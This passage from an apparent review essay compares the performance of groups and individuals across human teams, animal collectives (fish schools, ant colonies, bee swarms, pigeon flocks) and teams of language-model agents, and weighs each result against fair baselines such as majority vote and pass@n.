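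Groups beat a random member in 19 of the 20 tasks, but they beat the best member in only five. Depending on the task and conditions, groups ranged from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual. They did well at constructing words and recalling associations, but had no advantage in a game of Whac-a-Mole. The effect of complexity on room assignment did not generalise, as groups did relatively worse on more complex versions of Whac-a-Mole.

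The most useful predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could demonstrate that an answer was correct, which supports Laughlin's explanation of his own results. Creative tasks and tasks that people could divide were also associated with a larger advantage, and uncertainty about whether a solution was right with a smaller one. Hu and colleagues trained a statistical model on 15 tasks and tested it on the other five. It predicted the groups' advantage better than a model that used a standard classification of tasks, and the classification model did no better than guessing the average for every task. Five tasks is a small test, but predicting results on tasks the model has not seen is better evidence than explaining old results.

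Groups usually do better than their average member but rarely better than their best one. Beating the average member is therefore weak evidence that interaction produced something special.

### Do groups have a general intelligence of their own?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called general intelligence, or *g*. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether some groups are likewise better than others at nearly everything. They called the equivalent factor for groups *c*.

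The researchers assigned 699 people at random to groups, which did tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. They calculated a *c* score for each group from these tasks, then tested whether it predicted how well the group did on a different, more demanding task. They also measured each member's intelligence.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 40 groups of three | 152 groups of two to five |
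| Variance explained by the first factor | 43% | 44% |
| Variance explained by the second factor | 18% | 20% |
| Final task | Checkers against a computer | Architectural design |
| Weight of *c* in predicting the final task | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Weight of members' average intelligence | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The 43% figure reflects only a moderate tendency for groups that did well on one task to do well on the others. If five tasks all correlate with one another at $r$, the first factor explains $(1+4r)/5$ of the variance. The average correlation in the first study was 0.28, which gives 42%, but five unrelated tasks would still give 20%. A typical individual intelligence test has a similar first factor, which explains between 30% and 50% of the variance.

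Groups tended to have a higher *c* when their members had higher average social sensitivity, measured by a test of judging emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26). In the groups whose members wore devices to record who spoke, *c* tended to be lower when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also tended to score higher (0.23), largely because the women did better on the test of social sensitivity. The members' average intelligence predicted *c* only weakly (0.15), as did the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.19). Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

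These weak correlations made the study famous. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) takes them to suggest that collective intelligence is "more than just the sum of the individual intelligence" in the group. But *c* compares groups with other groups, not with their own members working apart. A *c* factor would still appear if every group suffered large process losses on every task, as long as the same groups always lost least. The finding therefore does not show that groups beat any of the usual baselines, and is not evidence of synergy.

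*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024) compares a group with individuals on an ordinary IQ test. People who discussed the answers through an online platform scored, as a group, 28 IQ points above the average individual. On the hardest half of the questions, the group got 70% right, compared with about 30% for the average individual. But a vote without discussion might also do far better than 30%, because wrong votes are spread across different answers, so beating the average member doesn't show that the discussion helped.

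### The critics of *c* and the reply

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017). They argued that the general factor explained little of the variance in many of the tasks, and that a few groups that barely tried could produce such a factor alone. Arithmetic supports the second point. Suppose nine groups in ten do their best and their results on different tasks are unrelated, while the remaining groups are bored and score two standard deviations lower on every task. Across all the groups, any two tasks will then correlate at about 0.26, nearly as much as in Woolley's first study. This shows only that boredom could have produced the pattern.

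Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta made the opposite criticism in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). They accepted the general factor but attributed it to the members' intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ. Turn-taking and the number of women made no difference. Social sensitivity correlated with IQ but had no separate effect on the general factor.

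Chance cannot easily explain the gap between the two sets of results. With only 40 groups, Woolley's first study could not have distinguished a correlation of −0.13 between *c* and average intelligence from one of 0.47, so its failure to find a significant link is weak evidence that none exists. But the 192 groups in her two studies together imply a correlation between about 0 and 0.3, while Bates and Gupta's figure of 80% of the variance implies one of about 0.9. Part of the gap arises because Bates and Gupta estimated an underlying factor with measurement error removed, which raises correlations. The studies also used different tasks, and a group's score will follow its members' IQ more closely on a task where one clever person can answer for everyone.

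In *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, responded with a much larger body of data, combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, which also predicted performance on other tasks. The way groups worked together predicted *c* better than the members' individual skill did. The proportion of women also predicted it, through social sensitivity. These results are a good answer to the worry that the original finding was a fluke of small samples, but they answer Bates and Gupta less completely, because how a group works together may itself depend on how able its members are.

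*g versus c* (2021), an independent review by Luke Rowe, John Hattie and Robert Hester, was more cautious. They found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on separate tasks, across 857 groups. In the few studies that measured IQ, members' average IQ had almost no correlation with group performance (0.06), which favours Woolley over Bates and Gupta. But about 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect the effects they were looking for, and the reviewers warned against accepting *c* until researchers could replicate it independently and show that it adds something beyond individual intelligence.

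More recent work on the room-assignment task supports the critics. Almaatouq and his co-authors analysed the groups' composition and found that members' skill at the task mattered more than all the other factors combined. Groups that took turns were considerably faster, but extra communication took more time than it was worth. The result is still compatible with a weak link between IQ and *c*, because it comes from only one task, and skill at that task matches the group's work more closely than a general IQ test does.

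Groups that do well on one task probably have some tendency to do well on others. It is unclear how much of this comes from the members' intelligence, and the answer may depend on the tasks. A general factor doesn't have to reflect a single underlying ability. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that *g* could arise if separate mental abilities help each other to develop. According to *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012), Woodley and Bell suggested that *c* could largely be a general factor of personality that appears at the group level.

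Even if IQ explained none of *c*, *c* could still come from the individual members, because people differ in more than IQ. Ben Weidmann and David Deming tested this in *Team Players* (2021) by randomly assigning each person to several teams. They predicted each team's results from its members' individual skills, and found that some people consistently made their teams do better than predicted. These people had no higher IQs than others, but they scored better on a test of reading emotions in faces. They seem to have carried part of the group's ability with them from team to team. An individualist can count this as an individual skill, although, as in Wilson's social manifestation thesis, it shows only when they are with other people.

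## Animal groups with abilities their members lack

Even the most able members of some animal groups don't account for what the group can do. A school of fish can follow a moving patch of shade even though no single fish can tell which direction the shade is in, and a group of 80 ants can move a load through a puzzle that a single ant rarely solves.

### A school that finds the dark

Golden shiners are small freshwater fish that prefer shade. Berdahl, Torney and colleagues (2013) studied how they find it in *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups*. According to Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013), the researchers put between 1 and 256 fish in a tank that was bright at the edges and dark in the middle. The dark region kept moving, and smaller dark patches drifted at random.

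Single shiners swam faster in bright places and slower in dark ones, but they did not reliably work out which side of them was darker and turn that way. Theiner reports that they did only slightly better than chance at keeping to the shade, which is roughly what one would expect of a fish that slows down whenever it happens to enter it.

The same speed rule steers a school, because shiners also stay close to their neighbours. Imagine a row of fish 100 cm across. At the bright end they swim at 12 cm a second, and at the dark end at 8. If the row holds together, it swings towards the dark end at

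$$\frac{12-8}{100} = 0.04 \text{ radians per second},$$

or about 2.3 degrees, and turns through a right angle in roughly 40 seconds. Once the fish are in the shade they all slow down and bunch up, and the denser cluster attracts more fish.

Schools became much better at this once they covered a large enough area, probably because a small drifting patch slows only a few fish in a wide school. According to the University of Bristol, performance kept improving up to 256 fish. A shiner probably can't tell how many others are in a school that large, so the improvement does not seem to require any fish to behave differently.

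Averaging can't explain this result because, unlike Galton's competitors, who each had a guess about the ox, a shiner has no estimate of where the dark lies that the school could average. Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, say that the school has a representation of the light gradient, consisting of the brightness at each fish's position. "Representation" may be a strong word, since no fish senses the whole pattern, but the school's direction does depend on the difference in brightness across it.

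But when other shiners swam in schools of 16 to 128 in a similar tank, the larger schools did no better than the smaller ones, perhaps because they were too big for the dark spot. Rummy-nose tetras did better than the shiners in that tank. Each tetra can sense which way the light fades, so it has less need of a school to make up for the lack of that ability, as a shiner does.

### Pigeons that already know the way

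Homing pigeons can find their way home alone, but *An associative account of collective learning* (2025) reports that flocks take more efficient routes. Averaging probably accounts for part of this. If each bird's heading is typically off by 20 degrees (one standard deviation) and the errors are independent, the average heading of 16 birds is typically off by only $20/\sqrt{16} = 5$ degrees.

A flock does more than average its members' routes. Pilgrim and colleagues describe how birds that have learned different routes compromise when the routes are close together, but follow one leader or split up when the routes are far apart. More experienced birds also tend to have more influence.

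In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro showed that pairs of pigeons could improve a route even as individual birds were replaced. They paired an experienced pigeon with a naive one, later replaced the more experienced bird with another naive one, and repeated this several times. The later pairs flew more efficient routes than single birds or fixed pairs that had made as many flights. No bird took part in the whole improvement, but each could fly home, so the group improved an ability its members already had.

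### Ants choosing a nest

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small cavities and move when their nest is damaged. Pilgrim and colleagues describe how a colony chooses its new site. A scout that finds a good site returns and recruits another ant, more vigorously if the site is better. The recruit inspects the site and may start recruiting too. Once the ants at one site meet each other often enough to detect a quorum, they begin carrying their nestmates there.

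In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) gave colonies and isolated ants a choice between two sites and varied the difference in quality. Colonies chose the better site more often than isolated ants when the difference was small, but less often when it was large.

A colony can favour the better site even if no ant compares the two. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model in which each ant just accepts or rejects the site in front of her. Suppose 60% of ants would accept the better site and 55% the other. A lone ant that moves into the first site she accepts picks the better one about 52% of the time. Now suppose a colony starts with one recruiter for each site, and every recruiter brings one new ant per round, who becomes a recruiter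 too if she accepts the site. After ten rounds the better site has on average $1.6^{10} \approx 110$ recruiters and the other has $1.55^{10} \approx 80$, which gives the better site a useful lead towards a quorum.

The same feedback can make a colony choose wrongly even when the choice is easy. Suppose 90% of ants accept one site, 30% accept the other, and the quorum is ten. If scouts find the poor site six rounds earlier, it will on average reach the quorum first, and the colony will move in. A lone ant that had seen both sites would be unlikely to make this mistake. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* supports the view that single ants can still make such comparisons, although some biologists had thought that living in colonies had made them lose the ability.

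Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, studied another weakness of lone decision-makers, which is that too many options can overload them. In a colony, most ants need to inspect only a few sites. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) brings together this and other differences between colonies and lone ants:

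| Situation | Lone ants | Colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference in quality | Choose less accurately | Choose more accurately |
| Large difference in quality | Choose more accurately | Choose less accurately |
| Many options | Prone to overload | Resistant |
| An inferior "decoy" beside two good options | May change their preference | Keep their preference |
| Two similar sites instead of two different ones | Take longer to move | Take less time |

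In the simulations in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, a decoy (a third, inferior option) changed what some individual units chose but not the collective preference. So a group can choose more consistently than its members. But nest choice isn't an ability that only an ant colony has, because a lone ant can also choose a nest and sometimes chooses better than her colony.

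### A swarm and a brain

When a honeybee swarm leaves its hive, several hundred scouts search for a cavity to nest in. Each returning scout performs a waggle dance. The angle of the dance indicates the direction of the site, and the dance lasts longer for a better site. Other scouts follow the dances, inspect the sites and dance for the ones they approve. The biologist Thomas Seeley, working with Kirk Visscher, found that scouts respond to the number of bees at a site rather than waiting for all the dancers to agree.

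In 2012, Seeley and his colleagues described a closer parallel between swarms and brains. When a monkey judges which way dots are moving on a screen, separate populations of neurons gather noisy evidence for each direction, and the first to reach a threshold settles the judgement. In models of this process, each population also inhibits its rivals. Seeley's team found something similar in swarms choosing between two identical nest boxes. Scouts butted dancing bees and gave a brief buzz, which made the dancers more likely to stop. They mostly did this to bees dancing for the other box.

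A simplified model shows how inhibition helps. If $x$ scouts dance for one site and $y$ for an equally good one, let each group recruit at rate $r$ and let each dancer fall silent at a rate $c$ for every rival:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(r-cy), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(r-cx).$$

It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{y} = c(x-y).$$

Stop signals make even a small lead grow, so a swarm can choose between equally good sites instead of staying on its branch until it starves. Without them, $c$ is zero, and a swarm split 52 to 48 stays split in that proportion.

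A scout can judge a nest site, though, whereas a neuron can't judge which way the dots are moving. Theiner therefore thinks the swarm mostly pools imperfect estimates, as in Condorcet's theorem, while the shiners solve a problem that no single fish can solve. *Temnothorax* colonies and bee swarms are also much simpler than brains. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) points out that the most complex collective circuits known at the time were simple compared with the neural circuits a single ant uses to find her way home.

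### The same puzzle for ants and people

Groups and individuals usually face different problems, which makes their abilities hard to compare. Longhorn crazy ants and people both move large loads, alone and together, so Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) could give both species the same puzzle in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. The ants and people had to move a T-shaped object through two narrow slits between three chambers, a task in which the obvious moves mostly fail.

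The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) compares how ants and people move a load through a maze. The ants, which treated the load as food to carry home, worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26, with a larger maze and load. Some human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture and wore masks and sunglasses, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load, much as the ants did.

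Larger groups of ants did better at the puzzle, while silent groups of people did worse than individuals. Groups that could talk performed about as well as their average member but did not match their best one, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, estimated from the paper's chart that about 60% of individuals, 17% of silent groups and 75% of talking groups solved the puzzle in under 13 attempts. On average, people outperformed ants, though the best ant groups beat the worst human ones.

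In the model that Dreyer and colleagues used to explain the ants' improvement, an ant that has just grabbed the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls whichever way the load is already moving. In a small group, one newcomer can change the load's direction, so it wanders. In a large group, the load keeps going until it hits a wall, then slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. Although no ant remembers the route, the direction of motion acts as the group's short-term memory.

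*Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025) tested this kind of movement with a small robot that stood in for an ant that knew the way. The robot pulled on a load that could swing around a hinge, and had to pull as hard as two or three ants to reverse the load's direction.

In the silent groups, too, the people who pulled first formed a majority, and the others quickly complied. They seem to have favoured the move they expected others to choose, which was often obvious but wrong. Ants lose less by conforming because they have no better plan to give up.

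Prof. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, concluded that for ants "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The comparison with a single ant isn't quite enough to show this. If a lone ant had a 3% chance of solving the puzzle, the chance that at least one of 80 ants working independently would solve it is $1-0.97^{80}$, or about 91%. The large groups' movement is better evidence, because they slid the load steadily along walls, which 80 ants wandering separately would not do. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* used a more demanding baseline, comparing real groups of these small monkeys with "virtual groups" that pooled the scores of animals tested alone. The real groups solved more problems, and solved them faster, because the marmosets persevered more in company.

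Crazy ants also clear small obstacles out of a load's way before it arrives. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* (2025) found that a fresh scent mark from a recruiting ant is enough to start an ant clearing, so she can appear to anticipate the load without having any information about it. Individual knowledge still matters for moving the load. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, quotes Feinerman as saying that collective motion alone would leave the load stuck in dead ends, and that ants who know the way help to free it.

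### Whose ability is it?

An individualist can correctly say that simple individual rules produce all these results, provided the account includes how the animals affect one another and where the walls and shadows are. Such an account supports ontological individualism, with the base widened to include physical surroundings as in Epstein's freezer example, and it meets the demand for microfoundations. The shiners' ability is only weakly emergent, since anyone who knows how each fish adjusts its speed and follows its neighbours can work out why the school turns.

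A collectivist can also correctly say that the school has the ability to follow the gradient and no single fish does. This supports the claim that a group can have abilities that do not summarise its members' abilities. The two statements answer different questions, one about what produces the ability and the other about what has it. Similarly, when twelve people stand in a circle, their positions fully explain the circular shape, but only the group has that shape.

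Wilson distinguishes "multi-level" traits, which either an individual or a group could have, from "group-only" traits. His social manifestation thesis fits the marmosets well, since each animal has perseverance but shows more of it in company. It fits the shiners badly because, even in a school, a shiner responds only to its neighbours and the light where it is, so it has no gradient sense for the school to bring out. Wilson thinks that social insects, too, probably require group-level psychological states.

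Wilson follows Huebner in crediting a hive with a minimal mind that can, for example, monitor and decide. He doesn't mean that it has beliefs and desires as a person does. Theiner has objected that a group mind should have minds among its parts, and that a hive is more like one animal whose parts are bees. Wilson replies that bees probably have some limited mental states of their own, and that philosophers readily consider companies as group minds even though companies also resemble individuals.

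Theiner's description suits a hive or an ant colony, whose members are close relatives with largely shared interests, but it hardly suits a school of shiners, where fish can join and leave and each seeks shade for itself. The school is therefore a poor candidate for being a single animal, even though it is the clearest case of a group with an ability its members lack.

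## Do groups of language-model agents beat the same agents working apart?

Singer and Garzino Demo expect deep discoveries to come from diverse teams of AI agents, not from one superintelligent agent. They argue from the history of science and from formal models of research communities. Researchers with different methods search more of the possible solutions, and one can often carry on where another gets stuck. A diverse community is also slower to abandon an unpopular idea. For decades many researchers blamed peptic ulcers on excess stomach acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few dissenters kept the bacterial explanation alive until there was decisive evidence for it. A community can also have both cautious and bold members, while one person finds it hard to be both.

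They think these benefits apply to AI because the benefits depend on the structure of hard problems, not on human psychology. But part of their case rests on Hong and Page's theorem, in which the winning team contains several kinds of solver. Most experiments on language-model agents use copies of one model, which are more like a team with only one kind of solver. Copies can give different answers because a model chooses its words partly at random, but they tend to make the same mistakes. So these experiments are better evidence about whether interaction helps than about whether diversity does.

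### What else the tokens could have bought

A team usually uses much more computation than one agent, so it may do better just because it makes more attempts. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that the usual performance measures don't separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of collaboration. They propose dividing the team's score by the best score a single agent can get with the same resources, and claiming synergy only if the ratio is above 1.

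Suppose a team solves 66 problems out of 100, and a single agent using the same number of tokens solves 60. The ratio is 1.1. But if the single agent had used its tokens to answer each problem several times and take a vote among its answers, it might have solved 68, and the ratio would be 0.97. Fan and colleagues therefore require the single agent to use the most effective method that involves no collaboration, though researchers can rarely be sure they have found that method.

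He and colleagues name their comparisons in advance. They grade a group against the $n$ independent agents that its tokens would have paid for, on what they call the equal-budget ladder:

- **Level 1.** The group is right more often than one agent.
- **Level 2.** It is right more often than a majority vote of $n$ independent agents.
- **Level 3.** It is right more often than pass@n, the chance that at least one of those agents is right.

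A group has to pass the levels in order, and it passes only if the difference is statistically significant.

No selection rule can beat pass@n, the rate at which at least one of $n$ answers is right, because a rule that has to choose one of those answers can be right only when at least one of them is. A group at level 3 must therefore have found some of its answers through what its members told each other.

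Each extra independent attempt also adds less than the one before. If one agent solves a problem with probability $p$, adding another agent to a set of $n$ raises pass@n by $p(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.3$, the second agent adds 21 percentage points and the tenth adds about 1.2. A team of ten therefore loses much less than a team of two when it gives up one attempt to make room for messages.

A group can fail to reach level 3 and still be useful, because pass@n assumes that somebody will recognise the right answer. When a computer can reliably check answers, as with a formal proof, people can get pass@n in practice by running agents separately and keeping any answer that passes. When nobody can check the answers, a vote is the realistic alternative, so level 2 matters more.

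### When every agent sees the same question

A study by He and colleagues tested three existing methods with agents running on a small Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. In debate, the agents exchange answers and reasons for two or three rounds. In DeLM, they share a message board, and in AOrchestra, a coordinator hands out parts of the task. The six benchmarks included science questions, long documents and software repairs, and every agent could see the whole question. None of the three methods beat a vote among agents working apart with the same number of tokens on any benchmark.

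Groups of four agents using a larger Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, showed no confirmed improvement over one agent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The groups were right 90.9% of the time with a message board and 89.9% with a debate. When agents answered independently, at least one was right on 94.8% of questions (pass@n), so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have scored only about four or five points higher than the groups. In one example the researchers describe, confident agents outvoted the only member that was right.

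A reviewer that picked the best of the agents' answers beat the vote on all four benchmarks where the researchers tried one. But the reviewer had 27 billion parameters and the agents had 9 billion each, so this is mostly evidence that adding a more able member helps.

He and colleagues explain these results by saying that a message mostly repeats what its reader already knows. That seems right for debates about exam questions, but it isn't true of every problem on which all the members see the same evidence. The members of each of Laughlin's groups saw the same equations, and the groups still broke the letter code in fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone.

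### When each agent holds part of the facts

The results are very different on HiddenBench, a collection of 65 hidden-profile tasks in which the facts all four agents know point to a wrong option. The table gives results for the 27-billion-parameter model. Pass@n varies because some ways of communicating use more tokens.

| How the four agents communicated | Correct | Pass@n for the same tokens |
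|---|---|---|
| Message board | 37% | 70% |
| Debate, two rounds | 69% | 70% |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that the facts were split | 84% | 73% |
| Shared record of everyone's facts, with comments | 88% | 69% |
| Each agent forwards only its own facts | 96% | 65% |

Even the message board passed level 2, though only 37% of its answers were correct. Level 2 is easy to pass on these tasks because agents working alone mostly vote for the wrong option that the shared facts suggest.

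The agents did best when they passed on facts and left out their opinions. In the debates, they drew conclusions from the few facts they had, and other agents adopted those conclusions instead of asking for the facts they lacked. In one case, an argument attached to the shared record misled even an agent that had all the facts. Stasser and Titus's students had a similar problem, since they mostly discussed what everyone already knew.

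The comparison with pass@n overstates the advantage a group would have in many real situations, because the independent agents never see each other's facts. He and colleagues also gave all the facts to one agent with the same token budget, and it was right 94% of the time. The group that forwarded its facts scored only 1.7 points more, or little more than one task in 65. So there is hardly any reason to run a group when all the facts can be put into one prompt.

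A task called DocSweep largely avoids this objection. Its answer is spread over a set of documents that every agent may open but none can read in full. When four agents organised themselves, they opened many of the same documents and were right only 20% of the time. When the researchers told three agents to divide up the documents and a fourth to combine their findings, the group was right 93% of the time, compared with a pass@n of about 17% for independent agents. A group following instructions the model had written for itself reached 86%. The independent agents had access to all the documents but failed because one agent can read only so much, which is also a common reason for people to work in teams.

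### Hubs that nobody assigned

He and colleagues also tested whether identical agents would organise themselves. On HiddenBench, each of four agents could read one message or give that right to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough of these rights to read every fact, and it answered for the group much as a single agent with all the facts would. Groups that could transfer reading rights answered correctly 67.7% of the time, compared with 49.6% for groups that couldn't.

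The researchers limited how much any one agent could read, so that no hub could form. The agents then built relays in which some members gathered facts and passed them on, and accuracy rose from 57% to 69%.

Hutchins's sailors divided up their arithmetic in a similarly unplanned way. But a group of agents that formed its own hub used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, and used about two-thirds of those tokens negotiating transfers or waiting for the hub. The group beat the vote but not pass@n.

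When the researchers appointed a hub themselves, the group was right 86.3% of the time and used about as many tokens as 11 agents. It went from 12.4 points below pass@n to 13.0 points above it. Of that 25.4-point improvement, 18.6 points came from greater accuracy and 6.8 from using fewer tokens, since pass@n is lower for 11 agents than for 21.

Only the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model formed hubs regularly. Three other Qwen models and GLM-4.5-Air never did, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so in fewer than 5% of runs. The rules were the same for every model, so whether hubs emerged depended heavily on the individual agents. This organisation is weakly emergent, and an individualist can explain it by the agents' decisions to give up their reading rights. The most successful organisation also worked by making one member well informed.

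### Can a group learn to be a better group?

Agents can also learn from working together. In their next experiments, He and colleagues had a group of four small Qwen agents attempt tasks, kept the outputs that passed an automatic check, and trained the model on them. They then formed a new group from the trained model and repeated the process.

On hidden-profile tasks, the group's accuracy rose from 51% to 89% over five such generations. Pass@n stayed near 65%, and an agent working alone stayed below 18%, so the trained agents still needed one another's facts. The trained agents also used fewer tokens. The 89% figure is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same 200 tasks to choose between candidate models.

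Training can even improve a group without making its members better at working alone. In another experiment with facts split among the agents, one generation of training left the agents no more accurate alone, but their group gained 17.7 percentage points on tasks that members of both generations could solve alone. Weidmann and Deming's "team players" likewise improved their teams without having higher IQs. In both cases, though, the ability belongs to the individuals. Only the trained parameters that all the agents share had to change. Wilson's social manifestation thesis describes this well, since each agent has a skill that it shows only in a group.

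The gains on PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles, are easier to explain. The group's score rose from 61% to 95%, but the score for a single agent's final plan also rose, from 42% to 77%. From the first trained generation on, the group submitted a valid plan nearly every time any member had one. The members got better at planning and the group chose well among their plans, so the gains are not evidence that the group could find answers that its members could not.

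Rewards for working together can also make a group worse. He and colleagues trained agents to find contradictions in a set of documents, and measured precision, the share of reported contradictions that were real. Before training, a group of four had a precision of 33%. Training with a shared reward for the team's result lowered precision to 15%, and training with a reward for each agent's own success lowered it to 12%. An agent that loses nothing by guessing wrong should report every possible contradiction, however unlikely, but each wrong report lowers the group's precision. The researchers then rewarded each agent according to its average contribution to the group's score, which economists call the Shapley value. Wrong claims now reduced the reward of the agent that made them, and precision rose to 58%.

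### How large should a team be?

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied group size with a simple guessing task. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag and guesses the country. In the pairwise version, one agent at a time tells another what it thinks, and each agent remembers at most eight messages.

With agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accuracy was highest with 16 agents and fell in larger groups. One of the flags was France's, which has vertical stripes of blue, white and red. Peru's are red, white and red, so an agent whose piece shows only white and red can't tell which of the two flags it came from. If a quarter of the pieces contain some blue, there is a 32% chance that none of four agents has seen any, and all four may settle on Peru. With 16 agents, the chance is only 1%. In Pavlova and Tanaka's example, 16 agents agreed on France, while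 64 split between France and Peru. Larger groups agreed on a wrong answer less often, but they split like this more often.

A large group might lose much less accuracy than the curve shows if it held a vote at the end. Pavlova and Tanaka measured the average share of agents who ended up with the right answer. If the right answer is France, and 60% of the agents say France while 40% say Peru, the group scores 0.6, although a vote would give the right country.

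Their experiments also support Singer and Garzino Demo. In groups of eight that could see each other's guesses, the best teams mixed GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5.4. The two models were about equally accurate on their own but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually matched the piece of flag it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country whose flag didn't match. Among agents that all saw the same guesses, advice on how to use those guesses raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.81. In the pairwise version, encouraging agents too strongly to rely on others spread wrong answers.

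Other tasks also give little reason to expect more agents to help. Before his main experiment, Riedl ran 7,150 games in which a group's guesses had to add up to a hidden number, with three to 15 agents per group. Each extra agent lowered the odds of winning by about 8%. At that rate, if groups of three won 80% of their games, groups of 15 would win about 60%. Larger groups are at a disadvantage in this game because each new member adds another guess to coordinate but no new knowledge. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of three and five agents on the Wason task, a logic puzzle. Discussion raised scores by 0.068 in groups of three and 0.078 in groups of five, and the larger groups did not do significantly better.

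The most useful evidence on larger numbers of agents comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), which compared ten separate teams of ten with 100 agents working alone. The best team beat the best lone agent on ten of 12 tasks with a measurable score, and on average the teams scored 27% higher. With only ten agents in total, one team beat ten lone agents by 10%, so the advantage grew with the number of teams.

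The advantage of working together didn't grow with the size of a single team. On all four tasks that tested a single large team, the team's score fell as it grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

One reason may be how much the agents have to read. If every agent in a team of 100 reads one message from each of the others, that makes 9,900 readings, compared with 900 for ten teams of ten. Separate teams can also pursue different approaches for longer, as Singer and Garzino Demo expect of communities of partly independent clusters.

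The largest gains came on tasks where lone agents rarely succeed. On the Carleson Formalization task, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best team scored 54.8. A computer-checkable proof has many steps, and a team can build on the steps its members have finished. In Lorge and Solomon's model of such multi-stage problems, a group can beat pass@n even when no member has facts the others lack. This is a good reason to doubt that interaction helps only when facts are split among members, although the study measured its budget in agents, whereas He and colleagues measured theirs in tokens.

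### Finishing sooner

Sometimes a team gets about as much done as one agent but finishes earlier. In *RoboTeam* (2026), language-model agents controlled groups of robot arms. A single agent and three kinds of team each completed between 27 and 29 tasks. In the first six hours, the teams completed 22 or 23 and the single agent 14. On tasks that both could do, the teams were typically 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. They used more tokens because more agents had more to read. A team that started extra agents only when there was work to share sent far fewer messages than the other teams and was only a little slower.

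A group that works faster can use the time it saves to do better work. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) had agents write a program for a robot to make toast. Four Claude Code agents, each with its own practice environment, produced a program that scored 92.2 after 4.9 hours. A single agent with a larger practice budget scored 63.3 after 13.7 hours. Two Codex agents sharing the work took 9.2 hours instead of the 14.2 that one agent took, but they only matched its score. These results cover one task and differ greatly between the two systems, so it's hard to know how much of the Claude Code gain would happen again.

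In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), six agents planned routes over two floors, with three agents on each floor. The team met both of the study's targets in 19 runs, compared with nine for a single agent. But the best of six agents working separately met them in 16 runs and was faster than the team. Most of the team's advantage over one agent therefore came from having six agents rather than from their working together.

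On long software projects, a team's work can also be less stable. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared a single agent with a team in which a main agent gave work to helpers. The team's advantage varied a lot between projects and was 18.4 points on a difficult networking library. But in the longest runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the team permanently broke 14.4 previously passing tests an hour, compared with 1.4 for the single agent. Part of this gap probably arose because the team changed more code in an hour, so the rates overstate how much less careful it was. Clashes with the helpers' code accounted for only 20 of the 359 tests the team broke.

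### Two million agents and almost no conversation

All these teams had a task and a reason to work on it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has more than two million members but no common task. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to find out whether collective intelligence appears by itself once there are enough agents. They used accounts that looked like those of ordinary members to post 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects.

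No one commented on 98.4% of the posts. At least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which many Moltbook agents run on, got 7.0% and 15.7% right when the researchers asked them directly.

The 35 questions that did attract comments allow a fairer comparison. At least one comment was right on four of them, and the discussion reached the right answer on three. Asked alone, GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. Most comments were superficial or irrelevant. To see whether the discussion contained useful hints, Li and colleagues also removed the explicit answers and gave the remaining comments to nine models. Three models improved, five did worse and one stayed the same. The largest improvement was three questions, and GPT-5.2's score without the comments differed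 by two questions between two tests, so these changes may well be due to chance.

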